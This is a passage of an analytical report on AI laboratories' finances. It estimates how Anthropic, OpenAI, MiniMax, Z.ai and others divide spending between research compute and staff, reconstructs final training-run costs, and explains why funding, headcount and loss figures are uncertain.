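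If so, the remainder that includes Anthropic's staff costs was about $5.8 billion, and the minimum ratio of R&D compute to staff spending falls from 1.4 to 0.7. R&D compute would be about a third of total costs rather than 42%. Based on the accounts alone, Anthropic might have spent more on staff than on R&D compute in 2025, but this is unlikely because all its other costs in the remainder would have to be very small for a fast-growing company.

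The figures for 2026 show Anthropic's total spending on computing more clearly, but they do not separate research from serving customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reported that this expense rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. In the first nine months of 2026, it totalled $18.8 billion, or 55% of all Anthropic's costs. Research took 60% of the company's compute spending in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures, but there is no good reason to assume the same share for 2026, when revenue in the first nine months was 13 times as high as a year earlier.

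For the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's adjusted operating profit, which excludes share awards, donations and settlements, was $5.4 billion higher than its operating result under accounting rules. Donation matching in the third quarter accounted for about $2 billion of the difference, so share awards cost at most about $3.4 billion, or 18 cents for every dollar spent on compute and infrastructure. The remaining $10 billion or so of expenses includes ordinary salaries, marketing and everything else.

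A rough calculation per employee narrows the range further. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic earned about $14 million of revenue per employee. Revenue was about 1.4 times compute and infrastructure costs in the first quarter of the year and 2.1 times in the second. Dividing revenue per employee by these ratios gives $7 million to $10 million of compute and infrastructure per employee each year. If 60% of that still went to research, research compute would be $4 million to $6 million per employee. Staff spending would equal research compute only if the average employee cost that much. If the average cost were $1 million, an invented figure, Anthropic would be spending four to six dollars on research compute for each dollar on staff, a higher ratio than MiniMax's or Z.ai's when all staff are included.

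Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also does not specify how the company will spend the money it raises. The filing offered 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. EconoTimes lists infrastructure, operating costs, and hiring or retaining staff among the possible uses. At the third quarter's rate of spending, the money would cover about six quarters of compute and infrastructure if Anthropic spent it on nothing else.

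### How fast compute spending has grown

Forecasters can establish the growth of compute spending more easily than its share of total spending. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, to an annual rate of close to $40 billion, while OpenAI's has grown threefold a year. Over three years, fourfold annual growth would multiply a compute budget by 64, and threefold growth would multiply it by 27.

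Epoch AI judged that Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic spent well below that in the first nine months, though its third-quarter rate would bring it fairly close.

The fourfold average also obscures the fact that growth accelerated during 2026. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were 3.8 times as high as a year earlier in the first half and 4.8 times as high in the third quarter. Third-quarter costs were 78% above those of the second quarter.

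Some of that last jump was due to price. Anthropic attributed its lower third-quarter margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, which was about half of the quarter's bill. If the short-term capacity cost 40% more per chip-hour than the rest, the $5 billion bought only what $3.6 billion would have bought at the usual price, and compute grew by 52% from the previous quarter while spending grew by 78%. The 40% figure is an assumption, but any premium paid for scarce chips would make spending grow faster than compute.

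None of this establishes that staff costs grew more slowly than compute spending at Anthropic, as they did at MiniMax. A few years of staff costs for the same quarters would settle the question. If staff costs tripled each year while compute spending quadrupled, the ratio of compute to staff spending would rise by a third annually. A ratio of 3 would become about 7 after three years. If both quadrupled, the ratio would stay the same.

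### OpenAI's research bill

OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, of which about $19 billion (56%) went to research and development and nearly $6 billion to sales and marketing. Research and development made up 64% of MiniMax's costs in the first nine months of the same year. The Decoder does not report how OpenAI's $19 billion was divided between chips and people.

The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, estimates that Microsoft, OpenAI's main cloud supplier, receives 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue (the direct cost of what it sells) and close to half of its total costs of $34 billion. Subtracting research and marketing from the total leaves $9 billion for cost of revenue and administration. Microsoft can have received at most about $7 billion of that, so another $9 billion or so must have come from the research and marketing budgets.

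If most of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were for research, they made up nearly half of its research and development costs, before counting computing from other suppliers. This inference is fragile because it depends on a newsletter's reading of the accounts. OpenAI may also count some computing as marketing, such as computing for people who use its products for free, and some of the payments to Microsoft could have been for things other than computing.

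MiniMax's accounts suggest a higher figure. R&D compute was 79% of its research costs, and the same share at OpenAI would be $15 billion. But the comparison is weak, because OpenAI may pay its researchers far more, relative to what it pays for chips, than MiniMax does. A figure between $9 billion and $15 billion seems plausible for OpenAI's research compute in 2025. That range is too wide to tell whether OpenAI is closer to the theory's compute-heavy laboratories or its evenly split ones.

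The split between computing and staff is even harder to work out for laboratories inside larger companies. Even the research and development line in Google's or Meta's accounts is little help, since it also covers products that have nothing to do with training frontier models.

### When the hardware does the research

Spending on research inference is hard to classify as either computing or staff, because it buys computing that does work a research engineer would otherwise have done.

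OpenAI, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, which would come to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. A thousand such researchers would use $600 million, about 3% of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. The mean may well be higher than the median, because a few people who run many agents at once can use far more than everyone else.

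The $2,400 is based on list prices, which outside customers pay. OpenAI's own cost of running the models is presumably lower. At the 40% gross margin reported for Anthropic in 2025, it would be $1,440 a day, or $360,000 a year. But if OpenAI is short of chips and could have sold the same capacity to customers, it gives up the full list price when it uses a model internally. If the chips would otherwise be idle, internal use costs little more than the electricity.

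How an analyst classifies this spending affects the results. Suppose a laboratory spends $70 million on compute, including $10 million for agents that do research, and $30 million on staff. Compute's cost share is 70% if the analyst counts the agents' compute as hardware, and 60% if the analyst counts it as labor. In the Cobb-Douglas case from the theory, doubling compute would raise research effort by 62% with the first share and 52% with the second, even though the laboratory has the same chips and employees.

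Cunningham and colleagues avoid this choice by treating research inference as a third input, but this requires companies to record the usage separately. MiniMax's categories illustrate the difficulty. Its serving line covers computing that supports commercial products, and its research line covers training and experiments. The company also uses its own language models for software development and routine tasks, which neither description clearly includes.

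At MiniMax, research pay barely rose in 2025 while R&D compute grew by 38%. The company may have bought more training runs for the same team, or agents may have done work for which it would otherwise have hired people, as its stated hope of "higher personnel efficiency" would suggest. The difference matters for forecasts because a team with more training runs could still run short of engineers, while one with more agents might not.

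### Whether the division is a good one

A company's cost shares can stand in for elasticities only if it has divided its spending well between computing and staff, and its income statement does not show whether it has.

MiniMax and Z.ai divide their spending between computing and staff in similar ratios, which is weak evidence that this division is the best one. The two companies compete in the same country for the same kinds of researcher and learn from the same published work. They may have reached similar ratios because both found the best division, or because both copied what seemed to work elsewhere.

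MiniMax's compute share rose from 43% to 80% in under three years. It should have stayed constant, whatever happened to prices, if the company had divided its money optimally every year and research had followed the Cobb-Douglas function throughout. Either the company divided its money suboptimally for part of that time, its way of doing research changed as it grew, or compute and researchers replace each other more or less readily than that function assumes. The early figures may describe a small team still looking for its first large cluster, in which case the 2025 share is the better weight to use. But it would then be unwise to apply even that share to a budget ten times larger.

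Anthropic paid a premium for short-term computing contracts, which suggests that it was short of chips. If so, compute's share of its costs would understate what extra compute could add. But the extra chips may have gone to serving paying customers rather than to research, and a premium paid to keep customers is weak evidence of the value of another experiment.

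## Cost reconstructions: what a model costs beyond its final training run

Company accounts show what a laboratory spent in a quarter or a year, but not what any single model cost. Outsiders can reconstruct part of that cost by estimating how much arithmetic the model's final training run took and what renting the chips would have cost. Comparing the total cost of a company's final runs with its R&D compute bill then shows how much it spent on experimental compute.

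### From operations to dollars

The calculation has two steps:

chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can theoretically do each second. Utilization is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

A training run of 3 × 10^24 operations on H800 chips costs $6.7 million at $2 per chip-hour. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It has the same peak speed, about 989 trillion operations a second, but slower memory and slower connections to other chips. At 25% utilization, it does about 8.9 × 10^17 operations an hour, so the run takes 3.4 million chip-hours.

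Outsiders rarely know the utilization or the price. Denain and Wu used ranges of 15 to 35% for the main phase of training and $1.50 to $3 for an hour of chip time, which gives these costs for the same run:

| Utilization | Chip-hours | At $1.50 | At $2 | At $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.6 million | $8.4m | $11.2m | $16.9m |
| 25% | 3.4 million | $5.1m | $6.7m | $10.1m |
| 35% | 2.4 million | $3.6m | $4.8m | $7.2m |

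The highest figure is almost five times the lowest. Two dollars per chip-hour has become something of a convention. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) still used it and described it as close to that year's median on-demand price for the chip in question. Two reconstructions may agree on a model's cost because they both assume this price.

The number of operations is usually an estimate too. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, only the parameters in use are counted.

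The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model to test the method. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, the formula gives $7.4 million for the main phase of training. DeepSeek's own figure was $5.3 million. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a less precise 8-bit format, in which these chips run about twice as fast. Doubling the peak speed cuts the estimate to $3.7 million, so an outsider's estimate could have been 39% too high or 31% too low, depending on which speed they looked up.

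*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) ran a similar check with its own formulas. It predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million was only about half of DeepSeek's, mostly because it priced a chip-hour at little more than a dollar.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million chip-hours for the main phase of training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. The total is 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek refers to the 2,048 chips it used as its own cluster, so the dollar figure is what renting them would have cost, not what DeepSeek paid.

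DeepSeek said its cost figure for V3 excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (Ablation experiments test how much one part of a design matters by removing or changing it.) The figure doesn't include salaries either. V3's post-training also drew on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model the company had developed separately.

The V3 paper's wording helps explain why readers came to treat $5.6 million as the cost of developing the model. The exclusion of research takes up one sentence, just after the sum is called "our total training costs", and the abstract gives the hours for V3's "full training" without mentioning any exclusion. Later writers often left it out too. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, repeats the number of chips, the 55 days and the $5.6 million, but not the excluded research.

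*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compared DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours with the 30.84 million used for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that performed about as well or worse. That is a reasonable comparison of training efficiency, but it is much less reasonable to compare DeepSeek's $5.6 million with an American laboratory's annual budget, which also pays for experiments, failures and staff.

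American laboratories could quote equally small numbers. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100-hours to train the larger of its openly released gpt-oss models, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). At $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024.

### Final runs as a share of the budget

Epoch AI estimated the cost of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 at about $5 billion. Press reports attributed $3 billion of this to training, and the other $2 billion, for research compute, depends on Epoch's guess of a two-year amortization period. Epoch also estimated that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released or announced from roughly the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025 cost about half a billion dollars, a tenth of the total.

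Most of that half billion was for one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated its cost by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price per chip, because it had better evidence about the cluster than about the amount of computation. Some of that evidence came from satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona. Epoch AI's ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends give $130 million, the high ends $1.2 billion, and the geometric midpoints about $390 million. Even with the high ends, final runs would be only about a quarter of R&D compute. If the reports had spread the research cost over four years instead of two, R&D compute would have been $7 billion and the final runs' share 7%.

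The spending figures came from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI found them broadly consistent with OpenAI's revenue and reported losses, which is only a loose check.

Denain and Wu repeated the analysis for MiniMax and Z.ai when the two companies' listing documents appeared. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

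Companies pay for a model's training months before they release it, so Denain and Wu started the spending period one quarter before the release period. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025. For Z.ai, they compared spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with the models it released from October 2024 to September 2025.

They handled the uncertainty by running 50,000 simulations, each of which drew utilization, price and any unpublished operation counts at random from their likely ranges and calculated the cost. Each simulation applied the same utilization and price to every model. This is sensible because an error in an outsider's guess at the rental price probably affects all of a company's models in the same direction and won't average out.

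### Checking the totals

Denain and Wu also mention that MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute, but that figure is for calendar 2024. Going by the company's listing document, MiniMax spent about $180 million over the twelve months that the 22.6% share covers, with roughly $37 million in the last quarter of 2024 and $142.4 million in the next nine months.

The share fits the larger total, $180 million. Denain and Wu's median estimate for Hailuo 02, a MiniMax video model, is $18 million, or about 40% of what the company spent on final runs. Final runs therefore cost between $40 million and $45 million, which is 22 to 25% of $180 million but about 30% of $141 million.

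MiniMax's share depends heavily on this one model, and Denain and Wu could only narrow its training cost to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. They call 12.2% a lower bound because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on video research.

Their article also gives two ranges for utilization during reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good attempts. The main text gives 5 to 20%, and the appendix gives 1 to 10%. The appendix's range would make these runs about three times as expensive, but the difference probably matters little for MiniMax. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists the reinforcement learning stage of MiniMax's M1 model at 512 chips for three weeks, or $0.53 million, so tripling that cost would add only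 about $1 million to final runs of $40 million or more.

All these shares are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the operations than of the money, because experiments use chips less efficiently. Z.ai's total also covers only computing it bought from others, and including its own machines would lower the final run's share further.

### An open model with complete records

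The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, develops the OLMo models and publishes nearly everything about them. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted the chip-hours used to build OLMo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The final runs took 1.49 million H100-hours. Development, meaning the experiments, failed runs and searches for good settings, took 6.85 million, or 82.2% of the total. At $2 an hour, the final runs cost $3 million and development cost $13.7 million.

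The share going to development varied by stage. It was lowest, at 68.5%, for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text, because the final pretraining runs were large. It was 97.5% in the middle phase, where the team tried many mixtures of carefully chosen data, and 91 to 93% for reinforcement learning. An earlier study of models from the same institute found a share of about 50%. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the added stages, each of which needs its own experiments.

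The final runs' 18% share excludes another 4.9 million hours that AMD chips at the Frontier supercomputer spent generating synthetic data, because an hour on one of those chips isn't equivalent to an hour on an H100. Counting each of those hours as a quarter of an H100-hour (an invented rate) would reduce the share to under 16%.

This is better evidence than the company reconstructions in one respect, because nobody had to guess the utilization or the price. But a nonprofit that exists partly to do and publish research may run more experiments per model than a company would.

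The institute's headline cost resembles DeepSeek's. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) put the cost of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million, based on 56 days on 1,024 H100s at $2 per GPU-hour. They say most of this time was spent applying a recipe already worked out on smaller models. The whole model family, including development, cost about six times as much.

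Their records also help test the utilization that outsiders assume. The chips reached about 41% utilization when training the larger model, above Denain and Wu's range. At that speed, 5.5 trillion tokens should have taken about 780,000 chip-hours, but the run took about 980,000 because of crashes and other engineering problems. Utilization over the whole period was therefore about 33%, just inside the range.

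### The division of costs in 2024

Before these disclosures, the most thorough reconstruction was *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). Its preferred method counts the value a model's chips lost during training, plus electricity, instead of the price of renting them. The hardware used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, but it kept most of its value after the final run, so the estimate for GPT-4 was $40 million, including electricity. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average.

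Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the staff and experiments behind the final run for four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B). Hardware made up 47 to 64% of the development cost, research staff 29 to 49% (including equity), and energy 2 to 6%. To estimate staff costs, they listed each model's contributors, guessed how much of their time each person had given, and assumed median pay of $330,000 a year.

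In 2024, this suggested that people cost nearly as much as chips. But the estimate of experimental compute now looks too low. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run. OLMo 3 took 5.6 times. Denain and Wu's shares imply ratios of about 4.4 at MiniMax, 8 at Z.ai and 10 at OpenAI.

Research staff make up a much smaller share of a model's cost when total development compute is a larger multiple of the final run's compute. If their share were 40% with a multiple of two, it would be only 14% with a multiple of eight, assuming the final run and staff cost the same in both cases. That would bring the 2024 estimates much closer to MiniMax's accounts, in which research staff received about 20% of combined spending on staff and R&D compute in 2025.

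Pay has risen as well. OpenAI awarded its employees $6 billion of shares in 2025, according to *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026). It had about 3,000 employees in the middle of that year, so the awards averaged about $2 million per employee, on top of salary. Neither the hardware figure nor the staff figure from 2024 is a good guide to a leading laboratory's costs today.

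Research costs also may not belong to a single model. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but they found no clear way to decide how much of this was for GPT-5. Some of the work behind the model dated from earlier reasoning models, some experiments failed, and some results will be useful for its successors.

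The final run can get cheaper while the research gets more expensive. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI had found better post-training methods, which let a smaller model outperform a larger one on many tasks. Finding and testing those methods took experiments, and projections at the time showed OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Anyone who tracked only final runs would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was cutting back.

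### Whether followers can spend less

If most R&D compute goes to finding out what works, a company that already knows should be able to skip much of the expense. The leader has to try many ideas at considerable scale and pay for the ones that fail. A follower can learn the results from publications and rumors, or train on the leader's outputs. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. If the leader divided its R&D compute as OpenAI did in 2024, a follower that needed no experiments could match its models with a tenth of that compute.

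Denain and Wu predict from this argument that followers devote a larger share of their R&D compute to final runs. MiniMax's share, 22.6%, seemed to fit this prediction. Anthropic has also said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. But Z.ai's share, 12.3%, was close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu conclude that estimates for three companies, with wide error bars, can't settle the question.

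MiniMax's share also depends on counting the video models. Without them, it could be as low as 12%, the same as Z.ai's. OLMo 3 doesn't fit the prediction well either. Its developers could draw on years of published work by others, yet they used more than 80% of their chip-hours on development.

Even accurate shares would be an indirect test. A follower that needed half as many experiments and half as much final training as the leader would spend half the money but have the same shares. The shares also depend on what a company makes. One that develops video, speech and text models has to run separate experiments for each, whether or not it is copying.

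Followers also save money just by being late. The Washington think tank CNAS projected that better hardware and algorithms would cut the cost of training a model of a given ability about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. A company one year behind would then pay a quarter as much for the final run, even if it had never seen the leader's work. The savings from being late are hard to separate from the savings from learning from leaders, because some of the better algorithms are the leaders' own ideas. A more direct test would compare the total amounts leaders and followers each spent to reach the same capability, over several generations of models.

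### Anthropic's correction

All these reconstructions need an estimate of the number of training operations. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had usually been too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, made the same point and acknowledged that publishing the figures has a competitive downside, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The 10^26 limit covers post-training as well as pretraining, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

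On H100s running at 25% utilization and costing $2 an hour each, 10^26 operations would cost about $225 million. The ranges in the table above give costs from $120 million to $560 million, and Anthropic's newer chips should lower the cost. Some of the models used considerably less compute than the limit. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, so a $225 million run would have been just over 1% of that.

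In the same discussion, the forecaster Vladimir Nesov explained how he had overestimated the training compute of one series of Claude models. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes, so he had worked backwards from prices and profit margins to about 650 billion active parameters, and assumed 120 training tokens per parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, that gives 3 × 10^26 operations. After Kaplan's statement he lowered his guesses to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10^25. The estimate fell by three quarters, although neither guess fell by more than half, because the parameter count affects the estimate twice, once directly and once through the number of training tokens.

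So the formula is most reliable where it is least needed, for developers such as DeepSeek and the Allen Institute that publish both model size and training data. For closed laboratories, the number of operations may be more uncertain than the utilization or the price. If outsiders have overestimated other laboratories' operations too, final runs take up even less of R&D compute than the published shares suggest. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's share is less vulnerable to this error, because its figure for GPT-4.5 came from the size of the cluster. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories regularly disclose how they allocate compute, which would let outsiders check such shares directly.

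The correction also affects estimates of how much progress research money buys. If a model reached its capability with a quarter of the compute outsiders had assumed, its algorithms were four times as efficient as they thought, while the company's spending was the same. If that error built up over three years in which efficiency appeared to triple annually, efficiency actually grew 4.8-fold a year. With research effort tripling each year, the return to research would then be 1.4 instead of 1.

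## Why funding totals are uncertain

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI told investors that it expected to spend about $22 billion that year and lose $9 billion, according to documents obtained by The Wall Street Journal (Fortune, 2025). Its audited accounts later showed costs of $34 billion. Its forecast of $13 billion in revenue was almost exactly right, but an estimate of research inputs based on its spending forecast would have been more than a third too low.

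Much of the gap may come from definitions rather than overspending. *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍* (赵, 2026), citing the Financial Times, puts OpenAI's 2025 loss at about $8 billion without share awards, credits for Microsoft computing and other non-cash costs. That is close to the $9 billion in the plan, so the plan probably left out most of these costs too. The larger total is the better guide to research inputs because share awards help pay researchers and credits help pay for the computing used in experiments.

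### What private companies leave out

Heninger (2025) points out in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies in 2025 and did not have to publish accounts. Such companies' financial statements to the public are probably accurate, because a false one could lead to a fraud suit, but the companies can choose when to make them. Heninger avoids annualized revenue, which is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, because companies report it only for some months, and they have an obvious incentive to choose good ones.

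Epoch AI keeps a database of such disclosures and press reports. It covers 11 companies and has 74 records of revenue, 60 of funding rounds and 51 of staff numbers, but only 14 of spending on compute.

OpenAI's audited figures became public through a leak. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, Zitron (2026) reported that the company paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for research and development in 2025, and he believes most of it was for training models. If he is right, OpenAI spent at least about $10 billion on research compute that year. This lower limit is somewhat firmer than what outsiders could infer from the totals alone.

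Outsiders can also search the filings of a laboratory's suppliers and investors. capefearadvisors counted 999 filings that named Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, 2026, before Anthropic had published any of its own. Smaller deals were often easier to see. SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, and that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic's much larger deals with Google and Amazon were included only in those companies' totals. Broadcom named Anthropic in a press release about a financing deal but called it "a customer" in the matching filing.

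A laboratory's own filing can also be incomplete. Anthropic's stated commitments of $895.4 billion exclude an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

### Laboratories inside larger companies

Epoch AI's estimates of how many chips each laboratory uses have the widest ranges for Google and Meta, which don't fully report their AI laboratories separately. The range for Meta Superintelligence Labs at the end of 2025 is 606,000 to 1.64 million H100-equivalents, so the top is 2.7 times the bottom. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of its computing fleet, and the top of its range is only 1.7 times the bottom.

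Separate accounts would only partly reduce the uncertainty. DeepMind published its revenue until 2020, but the figure included what its parent Alphabet paid it for internal services. Heninger quotes a source who calls that amount "completely arbitrary". Google would also have to decide how much of the cost of designing its AI chips to assign to DeepMind, since its cloud customers use them too.

### Disputed staff counts

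Data from market-research firms put OpenAI's staff at about 7,400 in September 2025, about twice the number in press reports. The two kinds of count had agreed until the end of 2023, and Heninger couldn't explain the difference. The firms don't always publish their methods, which can include collecting LinkedIn profiles and surveying companies. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has cautioned against the higher figures.

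Counts from 2026 disagree even more. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* gives 10,021 for June 2026 and classifies the organization as a financial services company. Its page on another OpenAI entity, *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?*, gives 464 for December 2025. Unify's *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* gives a total of 2,659 but lists 5,012 people in New York alone. The Financial Times's figure of about 4,500 is probably the most believable. AllMind AI's *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (2026) relays it, along with a plan to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year.

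Cost per employee depends heavily on which headcount is used. OpenAI's $6 billion of share awards in 2025 averaged about $2 million per employee based on a staff of 3,000, but would average $0.8 million based on 7,400.

Growth rates are less uncertain than totals, because a count that is always twice too high still grows at the right rate. The market-research data show OpenAI's staff doubling each year, while press reports show 1.7-fold growth. If staff account for 30% of research spending, switching between these sources changes a year's growth in research effort by only about 5%. Long extrapolations are much more sensitive to the choice of source. The market-research trend gives OpenAI 26,000 employees in July 2027, while the press-report trend gives about 7,400 that year.

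OpenAI is also hiring in sales and product development, so its total staff could double while its research teams grew much less.

### Net losses

Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Its net loss that quarter was $23.3 billion. According to Nolan, most of the difference between the two losses was an accounting charge on convertible notes, and a similar charge accounted for most of the company's net loss for 2025.

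Suppose a laboratory worth $100 billion borrows $1 billion from an investor, who can convert the loan into 1% of the company. If the company's value triples, the investor's claim is worth $3 billion, and the laboratory may have to record the $2 billion increase in what it owes as a loss. The loss involves no cash, and the laboratory can probably raise money more easily than before.

Investors record gains when the value of their stakes rises. According to AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mostly on its Anthropic stock, and a gain of about $50.5 billion on that stock in the second quarter.

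OpenAI had a similar charge in 2025, which is why published figures for its losses that year differ so much. The leaked accounts connect them:

| OpenAI, 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | $20.9bn |
| Loss from the rising value of investors' convertible interests and warrants | $41.6bn |
| Interest and other items (net gain) | −$2.1bn |
| Total net loss | $60.4bn |
| Part assigned to outside holders of members' capital | −$17.9bn |
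| Part assigned to holders of redeemable interests | −$4.0bn |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | $38.5bn |

Some reports gave OpenAI's total loss of $60.4 billion, and others gave the $38.5 billion left after OpenAI assigned part of the loss to other owners. Zitron described this step as removing costs and found it unclear. But group accounts normally include all of a subsidiary's loss and then divide it among the owners, which doesn't reduce what the company spent.

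The loss attributable to OpenAI grew almost eightfold in a year, from $5.1 billion to $38.5 billion, while its research and development spending grew about 2.5-fold, from $7.8 billion to $19.2 billion. The growth in research and development spending is the better figure for forecasting, because the growth in the loss mostly reflects OpenAI's rising valuation and its conversion into a for-profit company.

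### Pay in shares

Rising valuations also make it hard to say what a researcher costs. Suppose a laboratory pays a researcher a salary of $300,000 a year and grants her $1 million in shares, which she earns in equal parts over four years. The accounts show a cost of $550,000 a year. If the share price rises fivefold soon after she joins, that figure stays the same, but the shares she earns each year are now worth $1.25 million, so she receives $1.55 million a year.

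If the laboratory has 1,000 such researchers and spends $2 billion on R&D compute, compute makes up 78% of the combined spending by the first measure and 56% by the second, even though the chips and staff are the same in both cases.

A competitor would have to offer close to the current value to hire the researcher away, because she would lose the shares she hadn't yet earned. The relevant figure for the theory is the cost of hiring one more equally good researcher today, and neither the grant-day value nor the current value quite matches it. A new recruit might accept a new $1 million grant, or might know what earlier recruits made and ask for more. The uncertainty is greatest at the companies whose valuations have risen fastest, including Anthropic, which investors valued at about $965 billion in May 2026.

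### Double counting

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends all of it on the cloud company's servers. To supply them, the cloud company buys $6 billion of chips. The same money then appears in several statistics:

| Statistic | Amount |
|---|---|
| Investment in AI laboratories | $10bn |
| Laboratories' computing costs | $10bn |
| Cloud companies' revenue from AI | $10bn |
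| Cloud companies' capital expenditure | $6bn |
| Chipmakers' revenue | $6bn |
| Sum | $42bn |

The cloud company invested $10 billion in the laboratory in return for a stake, the laboratory spent the $10 billion on the company's computing, and the company paid $6 billion to the chipmaker. Each entry is correct, but adding them counts the same money more than once. A measure of research inputs should count the money once, when the laboratory uses the computing, and leave out any computing used to serve customers.

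Such circular payments happen in practice. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and received $17.2 billion from it in 2025. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes by the end of 2025 and has since offered a credit facility that Anthropic can draw on as Amazon delivers computing, according to capefearadvisors. The deal that finances Google's chips for Anthropic appears in the filings of Google, Broadcom and two investment companies, so adding up those filings would count the deal several times.

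Revenue is also hard to compare between laboratories when customers buy models through a cloud company. Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. In a hypothetical sale where the customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic would report $100 of revenue and $20 of marketing costs. A laboratory that recorded only its own share would report $80 of revenue and no such cost. The profit is the same either way, but research is a smaller fraction of total costs under Anthropic's method.

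In September 2026, reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at nearly $70 billion. Epoch AI's database now lists the figure as $50 billion because the higher number came from investors who had added cloud partners' revenue that OpenAI never received.

Totals of announced deals can also include money that nobody has paid. Nvidia said in September 2025 that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages. The full amount would be five times what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. In December, Nvidia's finance chief said the companies still had no definitive agreement, and Epoch AI now considers the deal probably canceled or on hold.

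### Public money

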